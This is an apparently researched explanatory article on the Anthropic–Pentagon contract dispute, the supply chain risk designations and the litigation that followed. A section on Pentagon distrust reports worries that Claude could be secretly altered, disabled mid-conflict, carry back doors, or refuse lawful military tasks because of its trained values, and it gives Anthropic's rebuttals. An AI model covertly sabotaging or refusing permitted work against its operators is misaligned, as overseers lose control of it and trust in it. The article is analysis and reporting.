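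On surveillance, Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. That claim has support from outside the company. In a 2012 case about a GPS tracker, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. The police rarely followed anyone for a month because it took too many officers. A model that can read a million location histories removes the same kind of obstacle for analysts, while the law stays the same. In a report released in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence found that agencies could now buy information about nearly everyone that they could once have obtained only through targeted investigations, if at all.

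One good reply to this is that ordinary software could link purchased records long before language models existed, so AI mainly makes an old practice cheaper and easier. Courts have also applied old law to new technology, as the Supreme Court did in *Carpenter*. Internal rules sometimes work too. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept its American location data separate, and told Wyden that it had allowed staff to search it only five times in two and a half years.

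A limit of that kind depends on the agency that set it and can disappear quickly. Trump's June memorandum rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Guidance issued with Biden's memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. The Constitution still protects those rights, but the new memorandum replaces the list of forbidden uses with a ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". That wording does not settle whether profiling a million phone owners is lawful.

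The department's best answer is that a company should not impose by contract a rule that Congress declined to enact. Members of Congress have known for years that agencies buy Americans' data. In 2024 the House passed a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The department can reasonably call that a democratic outcome. Anthropic would reply that it was not imposing a rule on the government, which remained free to buy a different model.

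## Why did Anthropic and the Pentagon fail to agree?

The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that, during the negotiations, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted a different supplier. The Pentagon kept negotiating. From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued by email and traded draft contract language. The emails became public through the court record on June 30. By the end, the two men were closer to a deal than either side had publicly suggested.

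### Friction before the talks

Anthropic was already on poor terms with the Trump administration in the fall of 2025. By September its usage policy had caused a conflict over surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. These agencies are outside the Pentagon, but the conflict raised the question of how far the government may use Claude to watch people inside the country, which Amodei and Michael were still arguing about in February.

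There was also a lot of ordinary political hostility between Anthropic and the Trump administration. Amodei had urged people he knew to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024 and had called Trump a "feudal warlord". Anthropic hired several officials from the Biden administration and lobbied against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering" and of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit itself.

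Anthropic tried to build ties with the Trump administration. It hired a former aide to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and put a veteran of the first Trump White House on its board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). It also sought money from 1789 Capital, an investment firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, but was turned down. Amodei did not help these efforts in January 2026, when he compared the administration's policy on exporting AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

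Michael took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025 and read through the department's contracts with AI companies. He complained to Pirate Wires (2026) that the Biden officials who signed the first Anthropic deals had not been paying attention. But the Pentagon under Hegseth had also signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, while the restrictions on Claude Gov were in force. As far as Anthropic knew, nobody at the department had objected to them. The department first insisted on "all lawful uses" that September, in the talks about GenAI.mil, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its second lawsuit.

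### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

By the end of the talks, Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions and was defending only the two red lines. It was also willing to narrow the red line on weapons. A spokesman said every version of the contract language Anthropic proposed would have let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defense "and similar uses".

Anthropic wanted to keep the restrictions because it thought Claude was too unreliable to run weapons by itself and surveillance law had not caught up with AI, as Amodei later said publicly. It also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. For example, an analyst could ask a lawful question about a foreign suspect and get back a file on the suspect's American neighbors.

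In an email of January 15, Amodei presented both restrictions as advice from the people who knew the product. He wrote that the proposals came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave" and did not second-guess the department's expertise in running its operations. This is a good argument about weapons, because a developer knows how its model fails and a customer might well want to hear about it. But Anthropic has no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should have, and reliability was never its only reason. It told the court that giving up the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values". The Pentagon could have answered a technical warning by testing the model, but testing would not have resolved an objection based on values.

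### Three months of emails

The correspondence paused for several weeks after the first exchange in December. Meanwhile, Hegseth issued his January 9 order on "any lawful use", which left Michael little authority to grant exceptions. Michael wrote in January that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei had not changed his view and restated the two restrictions.

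Michael told him that they were "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also wrote that the Pentagon recognized no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. This was a serious obstacle because Anthropic's offer to permit missile defense depended on that distinction.

In another email, Michael mentioned the threats the country faced and the need for trust. The government later cited the email as evidence that it had begun to distrust Anthropic during the negotiations. The District Court instead read it as a request that Anthropic trust the department to stay within the law. The judge found no mention of Anthropic being untrustworthy or a supply chain risk before the dispute reached the press.

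The dispute reached the press in January. That month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with The New York Times. Reporters quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". The two negotiators complained to each other about the "noise", and Amodei objected to senior officials' public statements.

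Anthropic and the Pentagon continued to negotiate. On February 15, after a meeting, Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language", in an email published in *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). The District Court described the private negotiations as respectful throughout.

### The hypothetical missile attack

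The most damaging story about Anthropic concerned a remark that Amodei may not have made at a meeting. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Michael asked him to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help because of its restriction on autonomous weapons, if Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. A defense official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a similar account involving an intercontinental ballistic missile, in which Amodei in effect offered to take the call and work something out.

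Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had offered an exception for missile defense. Michael said the conversation took place at a contract meeting on December 4, while the newspaper's official said it took place in January.

Michael's written accounts accuse Anthropic of different things. In the March 2 memo justifying the designation, he wrote that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which sounds like a general right to approve operations. He made a much narrower claim in a court declaration on March 24, explaining that he was referring to the December 4 meeting, where Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call "in real time" for an exception to one of the red lines. Anthropic denied ever asking for any approval role, and the District Court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations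 beyond the usage restrictions.

It is still unclear what Amodei said, but the accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A contract can permit missile defense without covering some other emergency. The military would then have to break the contract, forgo the use or ask the supplier for permission. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. Amodei could have offered to handle unforeseen emergencies by phone and thought he was being flexible, and Michael could have taken him to mean that the Pentagon had to call a software company before it could defend the country.

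The official's objection is reasonable, since a commander with minutes to act should not have to interpret a software license. The scenario is less convincing, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor switch it off. In a real attack, the military could have used the model first and argued about the contract later.

### The question about an operation

According to Albergotti, the second episode began when an Anthropic employee asked Palantir, the defense contractor that supplied Claude to the Pentagon, about Claude's role in a military operation. The operation was reportedly the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. A senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and informed the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had expressed any concern.

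Michael told the court that the person who asked was an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, and that the executive had questioned whether the use was proper. In his March 2 memo, he listed the episode among the reasons that Anthropic had become a greater risk and described the use as "clearly permitted" under the existing contract.

The two courts treated this evidence differently. The District Court noted that the government's record did not show whether the executive had doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the second designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Its majority saw a dispute over whether the contract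 allowed Claude to take part in an ongoing operation, which left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

A secondhand report of one question is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with a mission. Still, the question understandably alarmed officials. Anthropic was asking them to sign a contract with two restrictions whose boundaries were uncertain, and it seemed to be checking how they had used its product.

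### The ultimatum

On February 24, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth in Washington. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said he would love to work with the company. He did not describe the model as unsafe or insecure. But he said the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. Amodei repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defense.

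Hegseth ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27 (5:01 in press accounts) to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

On Thursday, chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or deploying autonomous weapons. He called its request "simple, common-sense" and said the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Fortune, 2026).

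Parnell said the Pentagon did not want to do either thing. If so, the restrictions would have barely limited it, at least for the moment, but Anthropic was also risking its government business to prevent something its customer said it had no plans to do. Anthropic wanted a promise in the contract that would bind the department even if its plans changed, while Parnell was offering a statement of current intentions.

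Amodei refused that evening. In his public statement, he accepted that the department makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that the two forbidden uses had never been part of Anthropic's contracts and that the company could not "in good conscience" add them now. He also pointed out that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

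Anthropic had received another draft from the Pentagon overnight and complained that it made virtually no progress on the two restrictions, according to Fortune (2026). In an email the day before the deadline, Amodei told Michael that the department's language seemed to "completely remove our redlines" and reminded him that American law permits some domestic surveillance. Michael responded publicly, calling Amodei a liar with a "God-complex" and accusing him of wanting to control the military personally.

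### What separated the final drafts

The last disagreement seems to have been about data on Americans the government can buy. The Decoder, which compared reports by The New York Times and The Atlantic, found that the two sides had made progress on the wording. The Pentagon agreed to remove "as appropriate", a qualifier that would have let it decide when its own commitments applied. But on Friday afternoon, Michael was still pressing for permission to collect and analyze unclassified commercial data, including location records and browsing histories. The Atlantic also listed credit card transactions, search histories and the questions people ask chatbots.

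Anthropic made a counteroffer that would have let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A court supervises that collection, but not purchases from data brokers, and Anthropic wanted its restrictions to treat the two differently.

Amodei gave the most specific account of the final disagreement in a memo to his staff, written hours after the talks collapsed. According to techyes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal*, he wrote that the department had been ready to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about analyzing bulk data. This is his side's account, from an angry memo for which he later apologized. But newspaper reports agree with it on the main point, and the law is also least settled on the analysis of purchased data.

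In these accounts, weapons appear to have been an easier problem than purchased data, though they took up much of the public argument. Anthropic had already offered an exception for missile defense, and the Pentagon insisted that it had no plans for the other weapons uses in dispute. But Michael wanted to use purchased data in a way that Anthropic wanted to forbid.

### Very close

Trump and Hegseth announced on the afternoon of February 27 that they would cut ties with Anthropic. Amodei and Michael kept negotiating while other officials prepared the formal designation.

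| Date | Negotiation | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | The sides still disagree about bulk data | Trump and Hegseth publish their directives |
| March 2 | | Michael's memo calls Anthropic a "hostile party" |
| March 3 | | Hegseth makes the formal determination |
| March 4 | Michael emails Amodei that "we are very close here" | Anthropic receives the notice later that day |
| March 5 | Michael denies that any negotiation is active | |

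Michael sent the email on the morning of March 4, after going over Anthropic's latest draft with the department's lawyers. In it, he thanked Amodei for being fast and appeared to attach new contract language. He wrote that he hoped it would work because he was "running out of time". The email is hard to reconcile with his memo from two days earlier, which described the company as an unacceptable threat to national security.

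Many people at Anthropic also believed that a deal was very close, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On March 5, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed discussions with Michael. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei described "productive conversations" over the previous several days about ways to work together within the two restrictions, and ways to replace Claude smoothly if that proved impossible. Michael then announced that there was no active negotiation.

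Amodei's memo is one possible explanation for what changed between the email and the denial. In the memo, which The Information published on March 4, Amodei accused the department and OpenAI of "straight up lies" and suggested that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. The leak cannot explain the designation, which Hegseth had already made. It may well have ended the chance of a settlement, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

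### Principle, mistrust, politics and publicity

The two sides disagreed on principle. Michael believed that the government should decide how to use the technology it buys, and Anthropic was prepared to lose a large customer over the two restrictions. But Pentagon officials spent three months editing the restrictions, which they had no reason to do if they would never accept a supplier's limits. Hegseth declared on February 27 that the department's position had "never wavered", yet five days later his negotiator was close to agreeing on a text. Unless Anthropic was about to give up both restrictions, the Pentagon was apparently considering some limit beyond what the law already required.

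Mistrust helps to explain why such small changes in wording mattered. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's policy on AI weapons under Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the department doubted Anthropic would be a reliable vendor, while Anthropic worried about misuse. A phrase like "as appropriate" is routine between parties who trust each other, but Anthropic could read it as allowing the Pentagon to disregard the whole promise. The Pentagon had similar fears about what Anthropic might count as mass surveillance once the contract was signed.

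Politics is a weaker explanation. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies AI in war, called the dispute "as much of a political fight as a military use issue", and a person familiar with the military's AI work said that Republicans were looking for ways to get rid of Anthropic. The Guardian and ProPublica also reported that Michael held stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor. Yet the same administration had given Anthropic its largest defense agreement in July 2025, when the company's politics were already known, and Hegseth was still praising Claude in February. Aside from politics, Anthropic also differed from Google, OpenAI and xAI over usage terms. Officials said that all three had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work.

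Publicity made it harder for either side to back down. Amodei's stance was popular with his employees and could help Anthropic recruit engineers before its expected stock market listing, so a quiet retreat would have hurt the company. Hegseth had set a public deadline and then called his decision final. Hornstein, writing in The Information, saw the dispute as both a battle over principles and a grudge match. The District Court thought it plausible that the Pentagon would have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic in public. The D.C. Circuit majority attributed Anthropic's exclusion to its refusal to accept a term the department considered essential.

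The genuine dispute over purchased data might have prevented a deal even if nobody had spoken to a reporter, but it does not explain why Anthropic was blacklisted after the negotiations failed. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had suggested that an easier way out was to "cancel the contract".

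## What can the government do to a vendor that refuses?

Canceling the contract, as Ball suggested, is among the mildest things the government can do to a supplier that rejects its terms. It can also ban the supplier from federal work for misconduct, exclude it as a security risk under either of two statutes, or order it to deliver anyway. In February Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to deliver, and he went through with the exclusion.

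### Buying elsewhere and ending the contract

The Pentagon can buy from another vendor without finding that the first did anything wrong. It sets its requirements, including the contract terms, and a company that will not meet them does not get the work. Anthropic never disputed this. A company that loses out can file a bid protest, a complaint that an agency broke the procurement rules, but it would struggle to win one after openly refusing a required term. It can still bid for the next contract.

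The government can also end an existing contract fairly easily. Anthropic listed the ordinary options in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, mainly to show how many the Pentagon had not used. Under the federal procurement rules, an agency can terminate a contract for convenience whenever that is "in the Government's interest", or for cause if the supplier breaks the contract. After a termination for convenience, the government generally pays for finished work and the cost of winding down, but not for the supplier's expected profit. A supplier that thinks it is owed more can file a claim and then take it to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Anthropic's 2025 prototype agreement was outside most of these rules, so its own terms would have governed how it ended.

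Terminating that agreement would not have removed Claude from the classified networks, because the Pentagon had access to it there through other companies. But an agency can order changes within the general scope of a prime contract, including changes to the subcontractors, or negotiate an amendment that removes a subcontractor. It can also refuse future awards to a company it does not consider "responsible", a judgment that covers business ethics as well as the ability to do the work.

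The First Amendment limits even these ordinary powers. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the amendment protects contractors from losing their work in retaliation for speech on public matters, although courts weigh the speech against the government's interests as a customer. An agency can therefore drop a supplier for refusing a term, but not simply for criticizing the agency in a newspaper. Anthropic had done both, and its lawsuits partly concern whether the government was responding to the refusal or the criticism.

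### Suspension and debarment

Debarment bans a company from new contracts across the executive branch, generally for up to three years. Suspension is a temporary ban during an investigation or legal proceedings. The usual grounds are fraud, bribery, antitrust violations and serious failures to perform, but anything else serious enough to cast doubt on a contractor's integrity can also qualify. The agency must give the company reasons and a chance to respond, and the company can challenge the outcome in federal court. Agencies may use debarment only to protect the government, not to punish a company.

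A debarment also restricts other contractors, which generally may not give the debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, according to a rule cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The rule has an exemption for commercial off-the-shelf products that might have covered the ordinary version of Claude, though perhaps not Claude Gov.

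Refusing a contract term is not an obvious ground for debarment. To debar Anthropic, officials would have had to stretch the catch-all ground and then defend their reasoning to the company. The supply chain statutes do not require misconduct, and in at least some circumstances each lets the government act before the supplier has had a chance to respond.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

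Congress wrote both statutes with foreign sabotage in mind. In 2010 it passed what became Section 3252, out of concern that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for using the law describe the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

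Section 4713 followed in 2018 and gives a similar power to the head of any executive agency. The Senate committee report on the bill gave two recent examples. Kaspersky, a Russian software company, had alleged ties to Russian intelligence, and the report linked equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE to Chinese government spying.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
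| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | A national security system | Information technology and telecommunications products and services of almost any kind |
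| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or its data |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute does not require one | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone in an emergency |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

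The 2018 wording is easier to apply to an American company in a contract dispute. It is hard to call Anthropic "an adversary" without accusing it of hostility toward the United States, but Anthropic is certainly a legal "person". "Manipulate" can also describe actions a company takes for reasons it considers good. Anthropic argued that both statutes cover only covert, hostile acts, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage. The two courts that heard its cases took different sides.

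Under Section 3252, the secretary has to consult procurement officials and then find in writing that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The department's rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. An exclusion covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons, and the technology the department buys to put in them. It does not extend to other agencies or to equipment a contractor acquires incidentally.

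Section 4713 requires the same two findings, but only after additional steps. An agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend excluding the supplier, and the supplier must get a chance to respond. If "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the agency can exclude the supplier first and hear its response afterwards. The exclusion can cover ordinary office technology as well as national security systems, but only in purchases where supply chain risk is already part of the selection criteria or the contract. The agency may reject the supplier's bids and order other contractors not to use it as a subcontractor. If the supplier sues, the government can show the judges classified evidence without showing it to the supplier.

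An agency's exclusion of a supplier under Section 4713 applies only to its own purchases, but it could start a process for excluding the supplier across the government. An interagency council can recommend the wider exclusion. The secretaries of homeland security and defense and the director of national intelligence can then issue the orders, each for a different group of agencies. They had issued no such orders against Anthropic by April 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

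The government had barely used the 2018 law before. Anthropic knew of no earlier designation under Section 4713, and it could find only one public use of any part of the law, against a Swiss company with ties to the Kremlin. Earlier uses of Section 3252 would be harder to trace, because that section lets the secretary limit what the department discloses.

### Ordering a company to sell

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders if he considers this necessary for national defense. The Pentagon routinely uses the act to have its equipment orders filled first. A company that willfully refuses a valid order can face criminal penalties. It can ask a federal court to block the order, but judges tend to defer to the president about what national defense requires.

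It is unclear whether the act could have removed Anthropic's restrictions. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had never offered a model without a usage policy. The Pentagon could reply that this exception covers matters like price and payment, and that a priority order would be of little use if the supplier could dictate how the military used the goods.

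Anthropic could have obeyed such an order easily. The two red lines existed only in the contract, so it would have delivered the same Claude Gov under a contract without those clauses. An order to retrain Claude to refuse fewer requests would have been a much more aggressive use of the act, because the government would have demanded a product that Anthropic did not sell.

As Amodei had pointed out, Hegseth treated Claude as essential when he threatened to use the act, but treated Anthropic as a danger when he threatened a designation. The District Court also considered the threat to use the act inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic was a saboteur.

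A supplier can be indispensable and unreliable at the same time. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's account of defense leaders realizing how much they depended on Anthropic and what losing access would mean. That dependence explains a fear that Anthropic would stop supplying Claude, but not a fear of hidden tampering, since a customer worried about tampering would hardly force an angry supplier to keep delivering new versions. The threats are easier to reconcile as bargaining tactics, because each gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing.

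Lawfare, a website about national security law, noted that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the act. But the administration had not entirely given up on forcing the vendor to comply.

### The February 27 directives

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He said that if Anthropic was not helpful during that time, he would use the full power of the presidency to make it comply, "with major civil and criminal consequences to follow".

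Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. Neither man named a statute authorizing these actions.

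The ban on commercial activity went far beyond the two supply chain laws. Amazon Web Services and Google each own at least a tenth of Anthropic, and both sell to the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's post forbade them to do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that the ban had no basis in statute and did not try to defend it, but by late August Hegseth had not withdrawn it.

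Civilian agencies acted on Trump's post before anyone had done the legal paperwork. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its government AI service the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize a Claude model. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons ordered Anthropic to stop work.

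### Michael's memorandum and the formal designations

Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation is dated Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael began with the contract, arguing that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" by restricting military operations more than the law does, and that this met the definition in Section 3252.

He also wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. Claude might also "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The department would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or back doors.

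Finally, Michael explained how a manageable business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat within months. He cited the usage restrictions, the approval role that Anthropic denied requesting, and the executive's question about a military operation. He also accused Anthropic of exploiting the talks for publicity and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This last complaint least resembles a security concern, and it became important in the California case.

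In the memo, Michael did not explain how Anthropic could reach a model running on a classified network. He also did not discuss milder measures, which both statutes require the secretary to rule out. He wrote the assessment while he was still negotiating with Amodei, although the department's rules assign the job to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael told the court that his office had taken over risk assessments of AI suppliers after reorganizations in 2025.

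On March 3, the department's acquisition chief and its chief information officer recommended the designation based on this memo, and Hegseth signed determinations under both statutes. He invoked Section 4713's emergency exception in one sentence, asserting that the matter was urgent without giving a reason. He applied the designation to all of Anthropic's products and authorized every type of exclusion the statute allows.

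Anthropic received two letters on March 4, one for each statute, and sued five days later. It first saw the memo on March 19. The department later reconsidered the Section 4713 designation at Anthropic's request and evidently kept it. According to the D.C. Circuit's docket, Anthropic had the decision by June 4, and the court soon combined Anthropic's case with a second petition.

The chief information officer also ordered the whole department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The District Court dates this order March 5 and Anthropic's brief dates it March 6, so the deadline was September 1 or 2. The order covered all of the department's systems and networks, including those unrelated to national security, and required officials to write the ban into current and future contracts with defense companies. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that Hegseth had canceled its agreement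 worth up to $200 million. In California, however, the government argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The judge said this was because her own temporary order had blocked the government's actions.

### Why the Pentagon might distrust a model it had tested

The department's best argument starts from a fact both sides accept, that nobody can fully inspect a language model. Engineers can read the code of ordinary software, but a model consists of billions of numbers, so testers mostly have to give it prompts and judge the answers. It may pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to try, so a customer has to place some trust in the people who trained it.

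Anthropic trains values into its models and wrote what it calls a constitution for Claude, with principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. The D.C. Circuit majority quoted Amodei's description of this training as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic was also telling the Pentagon that it objected to two military uses on principle. An officer could reasonably wonder whether a future Claude would hold back on tasks that resembled those uses, even under a contract that permitted everything.

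Michael made this argument on a podcast on March 6. Semafor quoted him as worrying that Claude had a "policy bias based on their constitution, their culture, their people". Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, emphasized in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that operations become uncertain when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

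In the California case, the government went further and argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract said. This is more plausible than the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle, and it explains why the department might keep using an already tested version for another six months while refusing new ones. But it is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, because if Anthropic might tamper with its models regardless of the contract, its signature on an "any lawful use" clause would not have made Claude any safer.

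Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model on the Pentagon's classified systems and that the model does not change by itself. Each new version completely replaces the old one after the department and its cloud providers have tested it, and the department decides when to install it. The government did not dispute any of this, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether the company could be trusted. Anthropic also argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

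That is a strong answer to the charge of sabotage, but a weaker one to the worry that Anthropic's openly stated values might affect Claude's behavior in ways neither side could predict. The Pentagon could sensibly choose another supplier for that reason alone, although other developers also train their models to behave in particular ways. But to exclude Anthropic under the supply chain statutes, the Pentagon had to claim the more serious risk that the company would sabotage or manipulate the product.

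### One contractor and three uses of Claude

Suppose a company builds drones for the Air Force and uses Claude in the drones' targeting software. Its payroll department also uses Claude to check timesheets. In a separate project for the Department of Agriculture, the company uses Claude to answer farmers' questions.

| Government action | Drone | Payroll | Agriculture project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon ends its own agreement with Anthropic | No effect | No effect | No effect |
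| The Pentagon has the contractor replace Claude in the drone | Barred | No effect | No effect |
| An agency debars Anthropic | New subcontracts mostly barred | No effect | New subcontracts mostly barred |
| Section 3252 designation | Barred | No effect | No effect |
| Section 4713 designation by the Pentagon | Barred | Probably no effect | No effect without a wider order |
| Trump's post | Barred after six months | No effect | Barred at once |
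| Hegseth's post, read literally | Barred, perhaps after six months | Barred | Barred |

Only Hegseth's post covers the payroll software, and the government stopped defending that part of the post. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had likewise written in early March that the designation could not limit contractors' uses of Claude that were unrelated to their Pentagon contracts.

Suppose instead that Claude is not part of the drone, but the company's engineers use an ordinary Claude subscription to help write its software. According to Wiley's summary of the hearing, the Justice Department told the California court that the Section 3252 designation did not forbid this, even for a national security system. The designation applied only where Anthropic was formally a subcontractor on the project. But in the D.C. Circuit, the government described the Section 4713 designation more broadly, saying that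 contractors may not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts". On that description, the engineers would have to stop using Claude for the drone's software.

Michael seems to have wanted the broader rule. On the podcast, he said he did not want Lockheed Martin to use Claude to design weapons for him, but that if Boeing wanted to use it to build commercial jets, it could "have at it". A week earlier, Hegseth's post had forbidden Boeing to do any business with Anthropic.

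If the company uses Claude to check timesheets for payroll, and the same software calculates the hours it bills to the Air Force, an official might decide that Claude is doing work on a Pentagon contract. The company could dispute that, or it could avoid the risk by switching its payroll department to another model.

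## Why did a California court strike the blacklisting down?

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9 to overturn three government actions: Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company, and the formal designation under Section 3252. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that all three were illegal. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, given it no chance to respond, and used a statute that did not apply.

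### The temporary order in March

Lin first had to decide whether to block the government's actions while the case went on. At a hearing on March 24, government lawyer Eric Hamilton conceded that Hegseth's post had "no legal effect", according to Law & Crime. Lin asked why Hegseth had called a decision final when it was not, and Hamilton said he did not know.

Two days later she granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for a plaintiff that is likely to win and needs protection in the meantime. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that she also saw "no legitimate basis" for inferring that a company that openly insisted on usage restrictions might become a saboteur.

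The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the defendants from enforcing any of the three actions. Anthropic had to post a bond of only $100. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers by ordinary legal means. The Pentagon continued to switch suppliers, and its lawyers later said it would finish removing Anthropic's products by September 30.

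Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so the government could ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, for an emergency stay. The government appealed on April 2 but never asked for the stay. In late April, Lin declined to pause the case in her court while the appeal and the D.C. Circuit case continued, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*. Both sides then requested summary judgment, a decision without a trial that is available when no important facts are in dispute.

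Anthropic had made five claims, two of them under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions.

| Claim | Result on August 27 |
|---|---|
| The government retaliated against Anthropic's speech | Anthropic won against the Pentagon and every agency that acted on Trump's order |
| Anthropic got no notice or hearing | Anthropic won against the same defendants |
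| Hegseth's post and the designation violated the APA | Anthropic won against Hegseth and the Pentagon |
| Agencies cut off Anthropic without legal authority, also an APA claim | Anthropic won against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, and lost against five |
| Trump exceeded his constitutional powers | The government won |

### Was Anthropic punished for its speech or its refusal?

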